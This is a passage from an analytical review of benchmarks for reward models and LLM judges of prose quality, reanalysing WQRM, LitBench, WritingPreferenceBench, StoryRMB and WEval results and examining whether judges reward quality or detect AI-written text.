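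If every judgement counts equally instead, WQRM's scores imply about 3,310 correct answers out of 4,729, or 70.0%. This weighting still counts each pair twice in every dataset except LM Arena. Counting each distinct pair once raises LM Arena's share from 41% to 59% and lowers WQRM's average to 64.4%.

| Model | Unweighted mean | Weighted by judgements | Weighted by distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
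| WQRM (PR) | 74.3 | 70.0 | 64.4 |
| WQRM, R variant | 73.4 | 70.4 | 64.7 |
| Llama, best version | 70.2 | 69.8 | 64.8 |
| Pangram | 65.0 | 63.4 | 59.0 |
| o3 | 64.3 | 58.2 | 58.6 |
| Skywork | 60.5 | 62.6 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 54.3 | 49.0 | 50.9 |
| o1 | 51.7 | 46.2 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 40.9 | 39.1 | 43.9 |

The broad ranking stays the same when the mean is weighted by judgements or by distinct pairs, with the trained models at the top and GPT-4o at the bottom. However, WQRM loses first place under both weightings, and o3 drops below Skywork. WQRM leads o3 by 10 points in the unweighted mean, by about 12 when weighted by judgements and by about 6 when weighted by distinct pairs.

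The right average depends on what it is used for. The unweighted mean suits someone who thinks the five kinds of comparison matter equally. A weighted mean estimates accuracy on a pair drawn at random from the benchmark, but the mix of pairs reflects how much data was available, not how people would use a reward model. A developer who wants a judge for a particular kind of text would learn more from accuracy on the dataset most like that text.

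### Why every system struggles on LM Arena

No system in the 2025 comparison reached 60% on LM Arena, and WQRM's 51.0% is indistinguishable from guessing. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the low scores come from the votes, because a crowd's judgements are broader and potentially noisier than those of experts. This is plausible because each label is one user's vote. In the reading study with MFA-trained and general readers, the low agreement among general readers implied that one person's choice on prompted AI text could be predicted at most 54% to 64% of the time.

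Noise can't be the only problem, though, because it pulls accuracy towards 50% but not below it. The encoder's P variant scored 46.8%, and Llama's PR version without rationales scored 44.3%. The margin of error is about ±2 points, so both had a slight but real tendency to favour the response that voters rejected. They were trained on professional edits of AI prose, so the likely reason is that professional editors and voters have different tastes. That would match the split between general and MFA-trained readers over prompted AI prose.

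WQRM also scores the texts without the user's request, so it can't account for a user who voted against a sonnet because they had asked for a limerick.

### Judges tested since

Two studies from 2026 report higher scores on LM Arena's pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested a range of LLM judges and reward models. Li and colleagues tested their *EnGRICH* judges, which read the request as well as both responses. Both studies call their dataset WQ_Arena. Li and colleagues' set has 1,959 pairs, and Wang and colleagues' scores for four scalar models all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,959, so the two sets are almost certainly the same.

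| Judge | Type | Accuracy on LM Arena | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 65.3 | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 12B with *EnGRICH* | Trained | 65.2 | Li and colleagues |
| o3 | Prompted | 64.3 | Wang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | Prompted | 63.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Prompted | 63.0 | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 63.0 | Wang and colleagues |
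| Qwen3 4B with *EnGRICH* | Trained | 61.2 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 12B | Prompted | 59.6 | Li and colleagues |
| Skywork | Trained | 57.4 | Wang and colleagues |

These results show that the votes contain considerably more signal than WQRM picks up. The results are weaker evidence that judges have improved since the 2025 comparison. Between the two papers, o3's score rose from 59.6% to 64.3% and Skywork's from 55.8% to 57.4%. Skywork is a scalar model with no random sampling, so if both teams used the same version, the change must come from the set-up, such as how each team formatted the texts. Differences of a few points between papers therefore can't safely be attributed to the models. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 got 25 fewer pairs right than the older o3, which doesn't suggest progress, though the gap is too small to show a decline.

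Special training still improved accuracy when Li and colleagues kept the set-up the same. *EnGRICH* raised Gemma 3 12B from 59.6% to 65.2% and Qwen3 4B from 55.5% to 61.2%. Rewarding only correct verdicts brought Gemma to 61.9%, so more than half of its gain depended on the other training signals. The trained Gemma judge answered 1,278 pairs correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1,279, although the two used prompts from different teams.

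Training on critiques doesn't reliably produce such a gain. Wang and colleagues also reward their judge when its critiques resemble human ones, but their 32-billion-parameter model scored only 61.6%, against 61.2% for the untrained model it appears to be based on. General skill as a reward model isn't a good guide either. Li and colleagues tested six publicly available reward models on seven benchmarks, and the two with the lowest overall averages scored highest on LM Arena, at about 59%.

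No WQ scores have turned up for the frontier models of 2026, on the whole benchmark or any part of it. The newest LLM judges in these tests date from 2025, and the later results cover only LM Arena, WQRM's weakest dataset. The comparison across all five datasets therefore shows only how WQRM did against the judges of early 2025. WQRM's lead over OpenAI's models had already shrunk from 33 points with GPT-4o to 10 with o3, mostly because o3 did better on Synthetic Mirror. LAMP-test would be the most informative dataset for testing a current model, because it is the only one on which o3 still did worse than chance.

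## Do high scores reflect quality or the recognition of AI-written text?

In every LAMP pair that WQRM trained on, the paragraph labeled worse came straight from a language model, and the one labeled better was the same paragraph after a professional had edited it. A model can fit those labels by learning what makes prose good or by learning to mark down prose that sounds like a chatbot. The two strategies often give the same answers in testing too, because Synthetic Mirror always labels the human text as better, half of the pairs in Art or Artifice set a human story against an AI one, and two-thirds of the pairs in LAMP-test include a human edit.

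Whether a reward model measures quality or detects AI style matters when people use it for other tasks. A detector of AI style wouldn't help them choose between two drafts by human writers, and it would give low scores to AI prose that readers like. A language model trained to score well on it would get better at producing text that is hard to recognize as AI-written, which may or may not be better writing.

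### What a detector scores on the benchmark

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the AI detector Pangram as a control. It scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror, but its scores were indistinguishable from guessing on Style Mimic (47.3%), where people wrote both texts, and on LM Arena (48.4%), where chatbots wrote both. It did slightly better than chance on LAMP-test (56.5%), where every paragraph began as AI text.

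Pangram's 72.6% on Art or Artifice is also about what pure detection would earn. The researchers report near-perfect results on the human-AI pairs there. If Pangram got all 36 of those right and guessed on the other 36, it would score 75%. (With the stated 25% share of human-AI pairs, it would score only 62.5%.)

The same arithmetic makes WQRM's 80.6% on Art or Artifice (58 of 72 pairs) less impressive. If WQRM got every human-AI pair right, it got 22 of the remaining 36, or 61%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 77%. That interval includes 50%, so a model that detected AI text perfectly and guessed on the other pairs could have produced the same score.

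Leaving out Synthetic Mirror removes the dataset on which recognizing AI-written text raises scores the most. The last column below also leaves out LAMP-test, which comes from the same corpus as WQRM's training data.

| Model | Mean of all five datasets | Without Synthetic Mirror | Also without LAMP-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM (PR) | 74.3 | 67.9 | 66.3 |
| WQRM, R variant | 73.4 | 66.8 | 63.6 |
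| Llama 3.1 70B, best version | 70.2 | 62.8 | 58.8 |
| Pangram | 65.0 | 56.2 | 56.1 |
| o3 | 64.3 | 63.5 | 70.8 |
| Skywork | 60.5 | 53.0 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 54.3 | 58.0 | 63.9 |
| o1 | 51.7 | 58.2 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 40.9 | 49.3 | 53.1 |

Without Synthetic Mirror, WQRM's lead over o3 shrinks from 10 points to 4.4, which is about equal to the margin of error on that difference if the two models' results are uncorrelated. GPT-4o's average rises to roughly chance, so it had been below chance mostly because GPT-4o preferred imitations to originals.

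Dropping LAMP-test as well puts o3 ahead. That is a little unfair to WQRM, because LAMP-test is the only dataset in which professionals ranked paragraphs of the length WQRM was trained on. But WQRM could be using a shortcut on LAMP-test too. Always ranking the three kinds of text in the same order would score higher there than WQRM's 72.6%, so that score needn't involve any judgement beyond telling the three kinds apart.

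### Evidence that WQRM does more than detect

WQRM isn't just a copy of Pangram. Its best evidence is Style Mimic, where it scored 67.3% and a detector has nothing to detect.

Training on professional edits didn't guarantee this result. The six Llama models that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on the P or PR examples scored between 88% and 100% on Synthetic Mirror but only 36% to 54% on Style Mimic, where three of them did significantly worse than chance. Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, similarly scored 90.3% and 34.0%. A model can therefore be very good at picking human text over AI text and still prefer a student's imitation to the acclaimed author's original. These models may penalise ornament and repetition, which LAMP's editors often cut but a writer like Strayed uses on purpose, though nobody has tested this.

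LLM judges may also do well on Style Mimic by recognising the passage or its author. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that frontier models can often name the person who wrote a text without a list of candidates or a web search, and that their accuracy depends on how much of the writer's work they probably saw in training. Style Mimic's originals are by writers such as Haruki Murakami and Joan Didion. If a current model scored 90% on it, the score might reflect either good judgement of writing or memory of these writers' work.

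Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested WQRM on partly edited text. They undid all the edits in the test passages, reapplied them one at a time, and scored each intermediate version. The median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, or about 1.6 points over the roughly eight edits in an average LAMP passage, although WQRM was trained only on passages with no edits or all of them.

This shows that WQRM responds to small changes, as the researchers argue. It is weaker evidence that WQRM judges quality, because each edit also deletes some AI wording or replaces it with human wording. A detector that scored text by how little AI phrasing it contained would also give a higher score after each edit. A better test would add control edits, such as random cuts of the same length or rewrites by another language model. If those raised the score just as much, the professionals' skill would explain little of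 the increase.

In an outside test, *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) compared WQRM's scores with faults that people had marked in news articles and in passages from MS MARCO, another text collection. On news, the score fell as the number of marked faults rose. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.48, compared with 0.25 for a yes-or-no label of "slop". On MS MARCO the figures were 0.19 and 0.15. The news result suggests that WQRM tracks particular faults to some extent, though even there the number of faults accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in its scores (0.48² is 0.23).

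### Scores for text that people wrote from scratch

Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that WQRM "doesn't fully know how to reward higher-quality human writing", so they compared people with language models using the version retrained with 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors and 80 by students. The award-winning authors scored a median of 8.9. Language models had medians between 4.8 and 6.6 when their prompts gave little detail, and the newest ones reached about 7.0 with detailed prompts. Students who worked from the same detailed content scored a median of 8.6.

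The researchers conclude that language models are far behind trained writers. They may be right, but the retraining makes the gap hard to interpret. The authors' paragraphs all carried a label of 10.0 and the students' a label of 7.5, so human authorship had become an excellent predictor of a high score. If the model had learned only to recognise human-written text, the prediction that minimises squared error would be the average label, (100 × 10.0 + 80 × 7.5) / 180, which is 8.9. The actual medians are 8.9 for the authors and 8.6 for the students, more than a point above the students' label. This could be a coincidence, but a model that distinguished human from AI text and barely separated better human texts from worse ones would produce very similar scores.

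### LLM judges usually lean the other way

Untrained language-model judges, by contrast, tend to favour AI-written text. Early work described this as self-preference. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues linked three models' preference for their own summaries to their ability to recognise those summaries. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) found a broader tendency. When language models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same item, they chose the model's more often than human judges did.

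The published version of that study used five models both as writers and as judges. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed its data to test whether judges favour their own prose in particular. For product descriptions, judges chose their own model's text over the human text 78.8% of the time, and other models' text over the human text 77.5% of the time. Across product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries combined, the own-model advantage was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The judges' shared preference for model-written text was far larger. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time.

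The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin declares a business interest in the question. Other studies in the same review found that judges favour models from their own family by 3 to 12 points, so they may prefer their own kind of prose in some settings. Still, a preference shared across models is consistent with GPT-4o's results on Synthetic Mirror, where it must have preferred Claude's imitations as well as its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) also found that much of the self-preference reported earlier reflects judges' uncertainty on hard items. Its evidence includes mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so the finding applies less directly to preferences in prose.

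Newer AI writing still benefits from this bias. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts with 100 stories by five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Human readers and an LLM judge rated the stories without being told who wrote them. The readers rated the AI stories significantly higher on only two of eleven qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and gave the AI and human stories similar scores for creativity (3.27 and 3.16 out of 5). The LLM judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities and gave every AI story full marks for creativity.

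The judge's bias is clear, but its size is hard to gauge because the judge gave high scores to both human and AI stories. The human stories averaged 4.90 for creativity, which left almost no room for higher scores. The human and AI stories were also written for different prompts, and Tutone and colleagues used only one judge, a large open model.

The result also appears outside fiction. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a Qwen model acting as judge gave them an Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses) of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's reviews. On the usual Elo scale, a human review would beat one by GPT-5.2 about once in 280,000 comparisons. The exact figure means little, but the judge probably almost never preferred the human review.

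Trained reward models differ in whether they score AI-written or human text higher. *ReMoDetect* (2024) found that an existing reward model scored chatbot text above human text, and used this tendency to build an AI detector. But Skywork usually scored the human text higher on Synthetic Mirror. The difference may depend on the model or on the kind of human text, since acclaimed fiction differs greatly from ordinary web prose.

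The bias could also weaken or reverse without any improvement in taste. *Frontier models need only one text* finds that frontier models now identify AI text about as well as Pangram. A judge that can do this and has learned to treat AI prose as bad would do very well on Synthetic Mirror. OpenAI's progress there between GPT-4o and o3 could come from better reading, or from better detection of AI text combined with a stronger tendency to rate it low.

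### One judge on two kinds of comparison

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the mix of human and model authors can change a judge's score. Its benchmark, StoryRMB, has 1,133 items, each with four stories for the same premise. The judge has to pick the best one, so random guessing gives 25%. Language models wrote all four stories in 624 items. In the other 509, one story came from a Reddit user, and that story is always the correct answer.

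When the researchers tested an existing method of scoring stories with an LLM, it chose correctly on 94% of the AI-only items and 54% of the mixed ones. While 54% is twice the rate expected by chance, the method still picked an AI story over the human one almost half the time.

The 40-point gap probably overstates the bias. For 394 of the AI-only items, the ranking came from four LLMs' scores, and human annotators then checked it, keeping the LLMs' order when they couldn't decide. Such labels should be easy for an LLM judge to match. In the mixed items, the researchers assumed that the human story was best and asked annotators to confirm it. They started with 600 items and dropped the 91 on which annotators were unsure, which leaves exactly 509, so apparently no annotator rejected a human story outright. That is surprising, because Tutone and colleagues' readers rated stories from the same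 forum about as highly as AI ones. The two studies used different AI writers, and StoryRMB excludes very short human stories, which may explain some of the difference, but the wording of the question may also have contributed, because it told annotators which story the researchers expected to win. If some of those labels are wrong, the judge's 54% is weaker evidence of bias.

Xia and colleagues also encountered the authorship problem in training. They first trained a reward model to prefer human stories to AI stories, and it scored below 30% on StoryRMB. They suspect that it learned superficial differences in language. To address this, they had language models write both texts in about 10,000 of the training pairs, and let only the model that wrote the "better" text see how a human author had continued the story.

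The proposed explanation for the failure is incomplete. A model that had learned only to pick the human story would get all 509 mixed items and a quarter of the others right, scoring 59% overall. The failed model had not learned a general ability to spot human writing.

WQRM's result on StoryRMB also counts against the simplest version of the detector explanation. WQRM chose correctly on 272 items, or 24.0%, which is no better than guessing. Even if all 272 were mixed items, it would have chosen the human story in only 53% of the mixed items, and the true figure is probably much lower. A general detector of human authorship would have done far better. WQRM may reward a polished literary style that *New Yorker* authors have and most Reddit users don't, or it may fail on whole stories because it was trained on single paragraphs.

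### Tests that would separate the two explanations

If both texts in a pair have the same kind of author, human or AI, a reward model can't use authorship to choose between them. Art or Artifice and LAMP-test already contain such pairs, but the main results for WQRM give only one figure per dataset. Researchers could split these results by type of pair without collecting new data. They could also check WQRM's accuracy on pairs to which Pangram gives nearly equal scores.

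Pairs in which the AI text is better would be more informative, because the two explanations then predict opposite choices. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had MFA-trained writers and language models imitate acclaimed authors. Expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted AI, but preferred the AI version in 62% of comparisons when the model was fine-tuned. On the fine-tuned excerpts, a model that judges quality as these experts do should usually choose the AI text, while a detector that still recognises AI text should choose the human one. I found no published WQRM results on these excerpts.

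The label "human is better" is reasonable when human writing is compared with text from prompted AI, because experts agree with it about five times in six. When the comparison is with fine-tuned AI, experts disagree with the label more often than they agree.

Even a clean test might not settle the question, because some readers may dislike AI style for good reasons. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) took ten winning stories from a flash-fiction competition and had GPT-4o write a story of the same length from each premise. Readers who didn't know the source found the AI stories more kitschy, even when they liked them better. The comparison covers only ten pairs and one older model, but if kitsch is a fault, a reward model that penalises it is at least partly judging quality. The scores mislead when the model also penalises harmless signs of AI authorship or rewards surface habits of human writers.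 For instance, *StoryAlign*'s final model tends to choose stories with more uneven sentence lengths than the reference stories, and Xia and colleagues suspect that it treats this human trait as a stand-in for quality.

Distinguishing human-written from AI-written text should do little to raise a reward model's score on LitBench or WritingPreferenceBench. Reddit users posted all the stories in LitBench, although some from 2023 onwards could be AI-written, and language models wrote every text in WritingPreferenceBench.

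## What do other benchmarks find, and does reasoning before the verdict help?

LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench test literary judgement more directly than much of WQ does, but their results seem to conflict on whether a model should reason before giving its verdict. A trained model did worse on LitBench when it wrote out its reasons before choosing a story, while the model with by far the highest score on WritingPreferenceBench reasons first.

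### Training and prompting on LitBench

Fein and colleagues compared models trained on Reddit votes with LLM judges that had only a prompt.

| Model | Type | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Trained, scalar | 78% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Trained, answers with one letter | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 73.1% |
| Best version with copied reasoning | Trained, reasons first | 72–74% |
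| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 70.2% |
| o4-mini | Prompted | 70.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Prompted | 65.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Prompted | 63.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Prompted | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | 58.1% |

With 2,480 test pairs, the top models each have a margin of error of a little under two points. The five-point gap between the trained models and Claude is therefore too large to be luck, even if repeated stories make the true margins somewhat wider.

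The comparison was fair to the LLM judges, which saw every pair in both orders and explained each choice before making it. Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts and, for each family of models, used the one that worked best on 500 pairs from the training set. In three of the six, the judge's task was to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, not which was better written. If a judge used one of those prompts, part of its score may come from its ability to predict what Reddit users like.

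An untrained Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the votes 58% of the time, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on 43,827 pairs agreed 78% of the time. The gain is smaller, at five points, for a developer who replaces a large commercial model with a trained small one, but the small model is also much cheaper. Fein and colleagues consider the best LLM judges a workable substitute when no training data exists.

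The benefit of size depended on the type of model. Prompted judges improved with size, though not reliably. The trained model that answers with one letter did about as well with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters as with 7 or 8 billion. Scalar models fell in between, and their small Llama and Qwen versions differed widely.

Accuracy may be close to the highest level the votes allow. In a later project, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 21,000 LitBench pairs agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs, only one percentage point more than the 8-billion-parameter model on the official test set. This is weak evidence of a limit, because the two tests used different pairs and the larger model had less training data.

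### The headline figures from WritingPreferenceBench

*Beyond Correctness* reports overall scores of 52.7% for scalar reward models, 53.9% for LLM judges and 81.8% for generative reward models that reason before they choose. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning.

These numbers aren't comparable because the two low ones are averages over several models in English and Chinese, while 81.8% is the English score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The three generative models average 64.6% over both languages.

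| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative, reasons first | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative, reasons first | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative, reasons first | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
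| Doubao-1.5-Pro | LLM judge | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | LLM judge | 61.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LLM judge | 49.3 | 52.0 |
| o3, high effort | LLM judge | 48.1 | 42.0 |

Without RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, the generative models' average falls to 58.1%, and their lead over the scalar models shrinks from 29 points to about five. RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar model, beat the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek version of RM-R1 in both languages and tied with the 14-billion-parameter version in English. This suggests that reasoning before the verdict is not the deciding factor, since all three RM-R1 models do it.

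Ying and colleagues don't explain why one model did so much better than similar models. Their discussion section still gives 62.5% as the score of the best bilingual reward model, although this one scored 81.8%. Its score of 85.9% on English scriptwriting is also odd. All but one of the other models' scores on that task fit a set of 23 pairs, and the exception fits 22, but 85.9% fits neither (20 out of 23 would be 87.0% and 19 out of 22 would be 86.4%). This could be a typing error that affects nothing else, but someone should repeat the test before a developer chooses a method because of it.

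The scalar average also has problems. It includes AceMath-7B, which Nvidia built to score solutions to mathematics problems, so its failure on poetry is weak evidence about reward models for prose. AceMath-7B's English results also match Skywork-Gemma-2-27B's to one decimal place in seven of the eight genres and in the overall average. Two unrelated models would almost never match this closely, so most of one model's row is probably a copy of the other's.

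Neither problem changes the average much. Dropping AceMath raises it from 52.7% to 53.6%. If the correct score for the copied row were 60%, the average would be 54.4%. But the likely copying error undermines the claim that a scalar model with 27 billion parameters does no better than one with 8 billion, because the 27-billion model's English score may belong to AceMath.

Ying and colleagues also describe both low averages as statistically indistinguishable from chance, which is misleading for individual models. A model that guessed on 1,200 English pairs would score between 47.2% and 52.8% in 95% of trials. Two of the four scalar models score above that range and two below it, and RM-Mistral's 62.6% is more than eight standard errors above 50%. Nine of the 14 LLM judges did better in English than guessing can explain. The averages are near 50% because some models picked the wrong text more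 often than not, and their low scores offset the high ones.

Doubao-1.5-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two best judges, were among the twenty models that wrote the texts. Any bias toward their own texts could have raised or lowered their scores as judges, depending on how often the annotators also preferred those texts.

This comparison tested general reward models and general judges on writing. None of them was trained on LitBench or LAMP, so the results don't show how well a scalar model trained for writing would score.

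### Genres and languages

Individual models' scores varied widely between genres, which Ying and colleagues take as a sign that the models rely on genre-specific shortcuts. Among the scalar models, AceMath had the widest gap within a single language, scoring 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing.

Those percentages are consistent with 2 correct answers out of 11 and 8 out of 13. An exact 95% interval runs from about 2% to 52% for 2 out of 11, and from about 32% to 86% for 8 out of 13. The intervals overlap, and this contrast is one of the most extreme among many, so chance could explain much of it. The samples for English poetry, scriptwriting and role-playing also appear to be very small, since almost all their percentages are consistent with totals of 25, 23 and 29 pairs, respectively.

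Scores on such small groups vary by chance. If a judge had a 50% chance of being right in every genre, its scores over the eight genres would have a standard deviation of about 9 points in Chinese and 6 in English, given the group sizes that the published percentages imply. The LLM judges' actual standard deviations average about 11 points in both languages. Sampling could therefore explain roughly two-thirds of the variance in Chinese but only a third in English, so some of the differences between genres are real.

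Among the larger genres, whether LLM judges did better in Chinese or English depended on the genre. All 14 judges scored below 50% on Chinese promotional writing (about 118 pairs), with scores from 28.0% to 47.5%. Every judge did better on English promotional writing (about 227 pairs), and 12 scored above 50%. In fiction, 13 of the 14 did better in Chinese than in English, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 80.2% in Chinese and 65.7% in English.

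Ying and colleagues report no consistent pattern in the differences between the two languages. This is true of the overall averages, but fiction and promotional writing show opposite patterns that partly cancel in those averages. The judges' preferences in advertising may differ from those of Chinese readers. But the two languages had different annotators and different writing tasks, so the Chinese annotators may have rewarded different qualities in advertisements than the English annotators did.

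An average over these genres is of little use to a developer who needs a judge for one of them. On Chinese slogans, most of these models are wrong more often than they are right.

### Newer judges on the same pairs

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* introduces LongJudgeBench, a collection of six datasets for testing judges on long texts. One is a sample of 526 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, covering both languages. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, a safeguard that Ying and colleagues don't describe using.

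They also report how often each judge picked the same position both times, a result that earns half credit. If a judge has accuracy a and picks the same position on a share i of pairs, its accuracy on the remaining pairs is (a − i/2) / (1 − i). The last column below uses this formula.

| Judge | Accuracy | Same position both times | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
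| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 have similar accuracies for different reasons. DeepSeek's choice depended on the order of the texts in 62% of pairs, but when it chose the same text in both orders, it was right 72% of the time. Kimi's choice rarely depended on the order, but it was right on only 57% of the pairs where it was consistent. DeepSeek would probably score below 72% if it had no position bias, because the pairs on which it was consistent are likely to be the easier ones. Even so, a developer could run DeepSeek on both orders and act only on verdicts that match, which would hardly help with Kimi.

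GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, which is within the margin of error of guessing. Its general ability didn't carry over to this task, and Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, did better. No judge in the table clearly improves on the best ones that Ying and colleagues tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores average 64.7% when weighted by the number of pairs in each language. The two studies used different prompts and samples, so a difference of a point or two isn't meaningful. The table also doesn't include the flagship models of late 2026.

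Adding a rubric to the prompt changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points for seven of the eight judges and raised it by 4.6 points for GPT-5.2. On another LongJudgeBench dataset, which consists of research reports, rubrics raised average accuracy from 55% to 71%. A rubric can list the topics a report must cover, but criteria such as "creative" and "engaging" are about as hard to apply as "better".

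The texts in the WritingPreferenceBench sample average about 3,500 tokens. Judges did no worse on the longer pairs than on the shorter ones, so length wasn't the main obstacle either.

### Picking one story out of four

Xia and colleagues report that GPT-4o, the best existing model on StoryRMB, scored 66.3%, where guessing would score 25%. They call GPT-4o's score far too low for practical use.

Picking the best of four stories is harder than picking the better of two, so GPT-4o's 66.3% can't be compared directly with pairwise accuracies. The Bradley-Terry model, extended to four options, gives a way to convert it. If the best story has strength s and each of the other three has strength 1, a judge picks the best of the four with probability s / (s + 3) and prefers it to any one of the others with probability s / (s + 1). A four-way accuracy of a therefore corresponds to a pairwise accuracy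 of 3a / (1 + 2a), which is 86% for GPT-4o.

| Model | Best of four | Approximate pairwise equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| StoryReward-Qwen, 8 billion | 75.0% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% | 86% |
| Grok-3 | 62.4% | 83% |
| StoryReward-Llama, 8 billion | 61.4% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.8% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5% | 78% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | 49.7% | 75% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 32.7% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3% | 49% |
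| WQRM | 24.0% | 49% |
| QRM, 8 billion | 14.9% | 34% |

The conversion is rough because the three losing stories in an item aren't equally good, but it suggests that StoryRMB is easier for LLM judges than LitBench or WritingPreferenceBench. This is probably because many of StoryRMB's labels began as LLMs' scores.

The ranking of judges depends on whose preferences the benchmark records. In the 2025 comparison on WQ, WQRM had the highest average and GPT-4o the lowest, but on StoryRMB, GPT-4o is the best existing model and WQRM is no better than chance. WQ gives heavy weight to professional editors and acclaimed authors, while StoryRMB relies on what LLMs rated highly, plus a large group of stories by Reddit users.

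StoryReward, the reward model that Xia and colleagues trained, comes in two versions. Training raised Qwen3-8B from 53.5% to 75.0% and Llama 3.1 8B from 24.3% to 61.4%. The training set has about 100,000 pairs:

- About 6,000 pair two human stories, with the more widely read one as the better text.
- About 30,000 pair a human story with a version that an LLM had deliberately damaged, for example by changing the ending.
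- About 10,000 pair two AI continuations of a human story, one of them written with access to the original continuation.
- In the rest, more than half of the total, an LLM chose between two AI stories.

LLMs played a large part in labelling both the training pairs and the test items, so some of StoryReward's gain may come from learning to match LLM judgments.

StoryReward-Qwen's lead over GPT-4o is also uneven. Xia and colleagues sorted the items by the quality that most separates the best story from the others. StoryReward-Qwen leads by 15 points where that quality is creativity and by 14 where it is coherence, but the two models are within two points of each other where it is fluency or relevance to the premise. The training seems to have helped most with qualities that depend on the whole story. StoryReward-Llama didn't benefit equally on every quality, and it did worst on fluency, at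 53.8%.

### Ranking responses by the requirements they meet

WEval, which Ren and colleagues built by dropping requirements from prompts, has the highest scores and demands the least literary judgement. It has 550 sets of five responses by DeepSeek-R1, and the correct ranking follows the number of requirements in each response's prompt. The requirements cover content, style, format and length, so checking some of them, such as a limit of 150 words, takes no literary judgement.

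| Judge | Rank correlation | "Instruction-level" score | Exact ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues' model, 7 billion | 94.6 | 97.3 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 93.6 | 96.8 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 85.4 | 92.9 | 60.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 91.7 | 45.3 |
| Writing-Critic-7B | 80.6 | 90.8 | 42.7 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.4 | 88.7 | 32.9 |
| Human annotators | 95.7 | 97.9 | 79.4 |

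The prompted 72-billion-parameter judge got the whole ranking right slightly more often than Ren and colleagues' trained 7-billion-parameter model, 78.7% against 78.0%. The difference is about four sets out of 550, so the two are effectively tied, though Ren and colleagues write that their model did best on all three measures by clear margins. The more useful result is that training brought their model level with one ten times its size.

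The middle column can't show what Ren and colleagues define it as, the share of responses placed in exactly the right position. Any wrong ranking of five responses misplaces at least two, so a judge that gets 78.0% of rankings exactly right could score at most 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.6, or 91.2%. Their model is listed at 97.3%. The published values closely match the share of pairs in the right order, which equals (1 + correlation) / 2. If that is what the column shows, the trained model ordered about 97% of pairs correctly.

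Accuracy can be that high here because the responses differ in whether they follow instructions. Human annotators barely did better.

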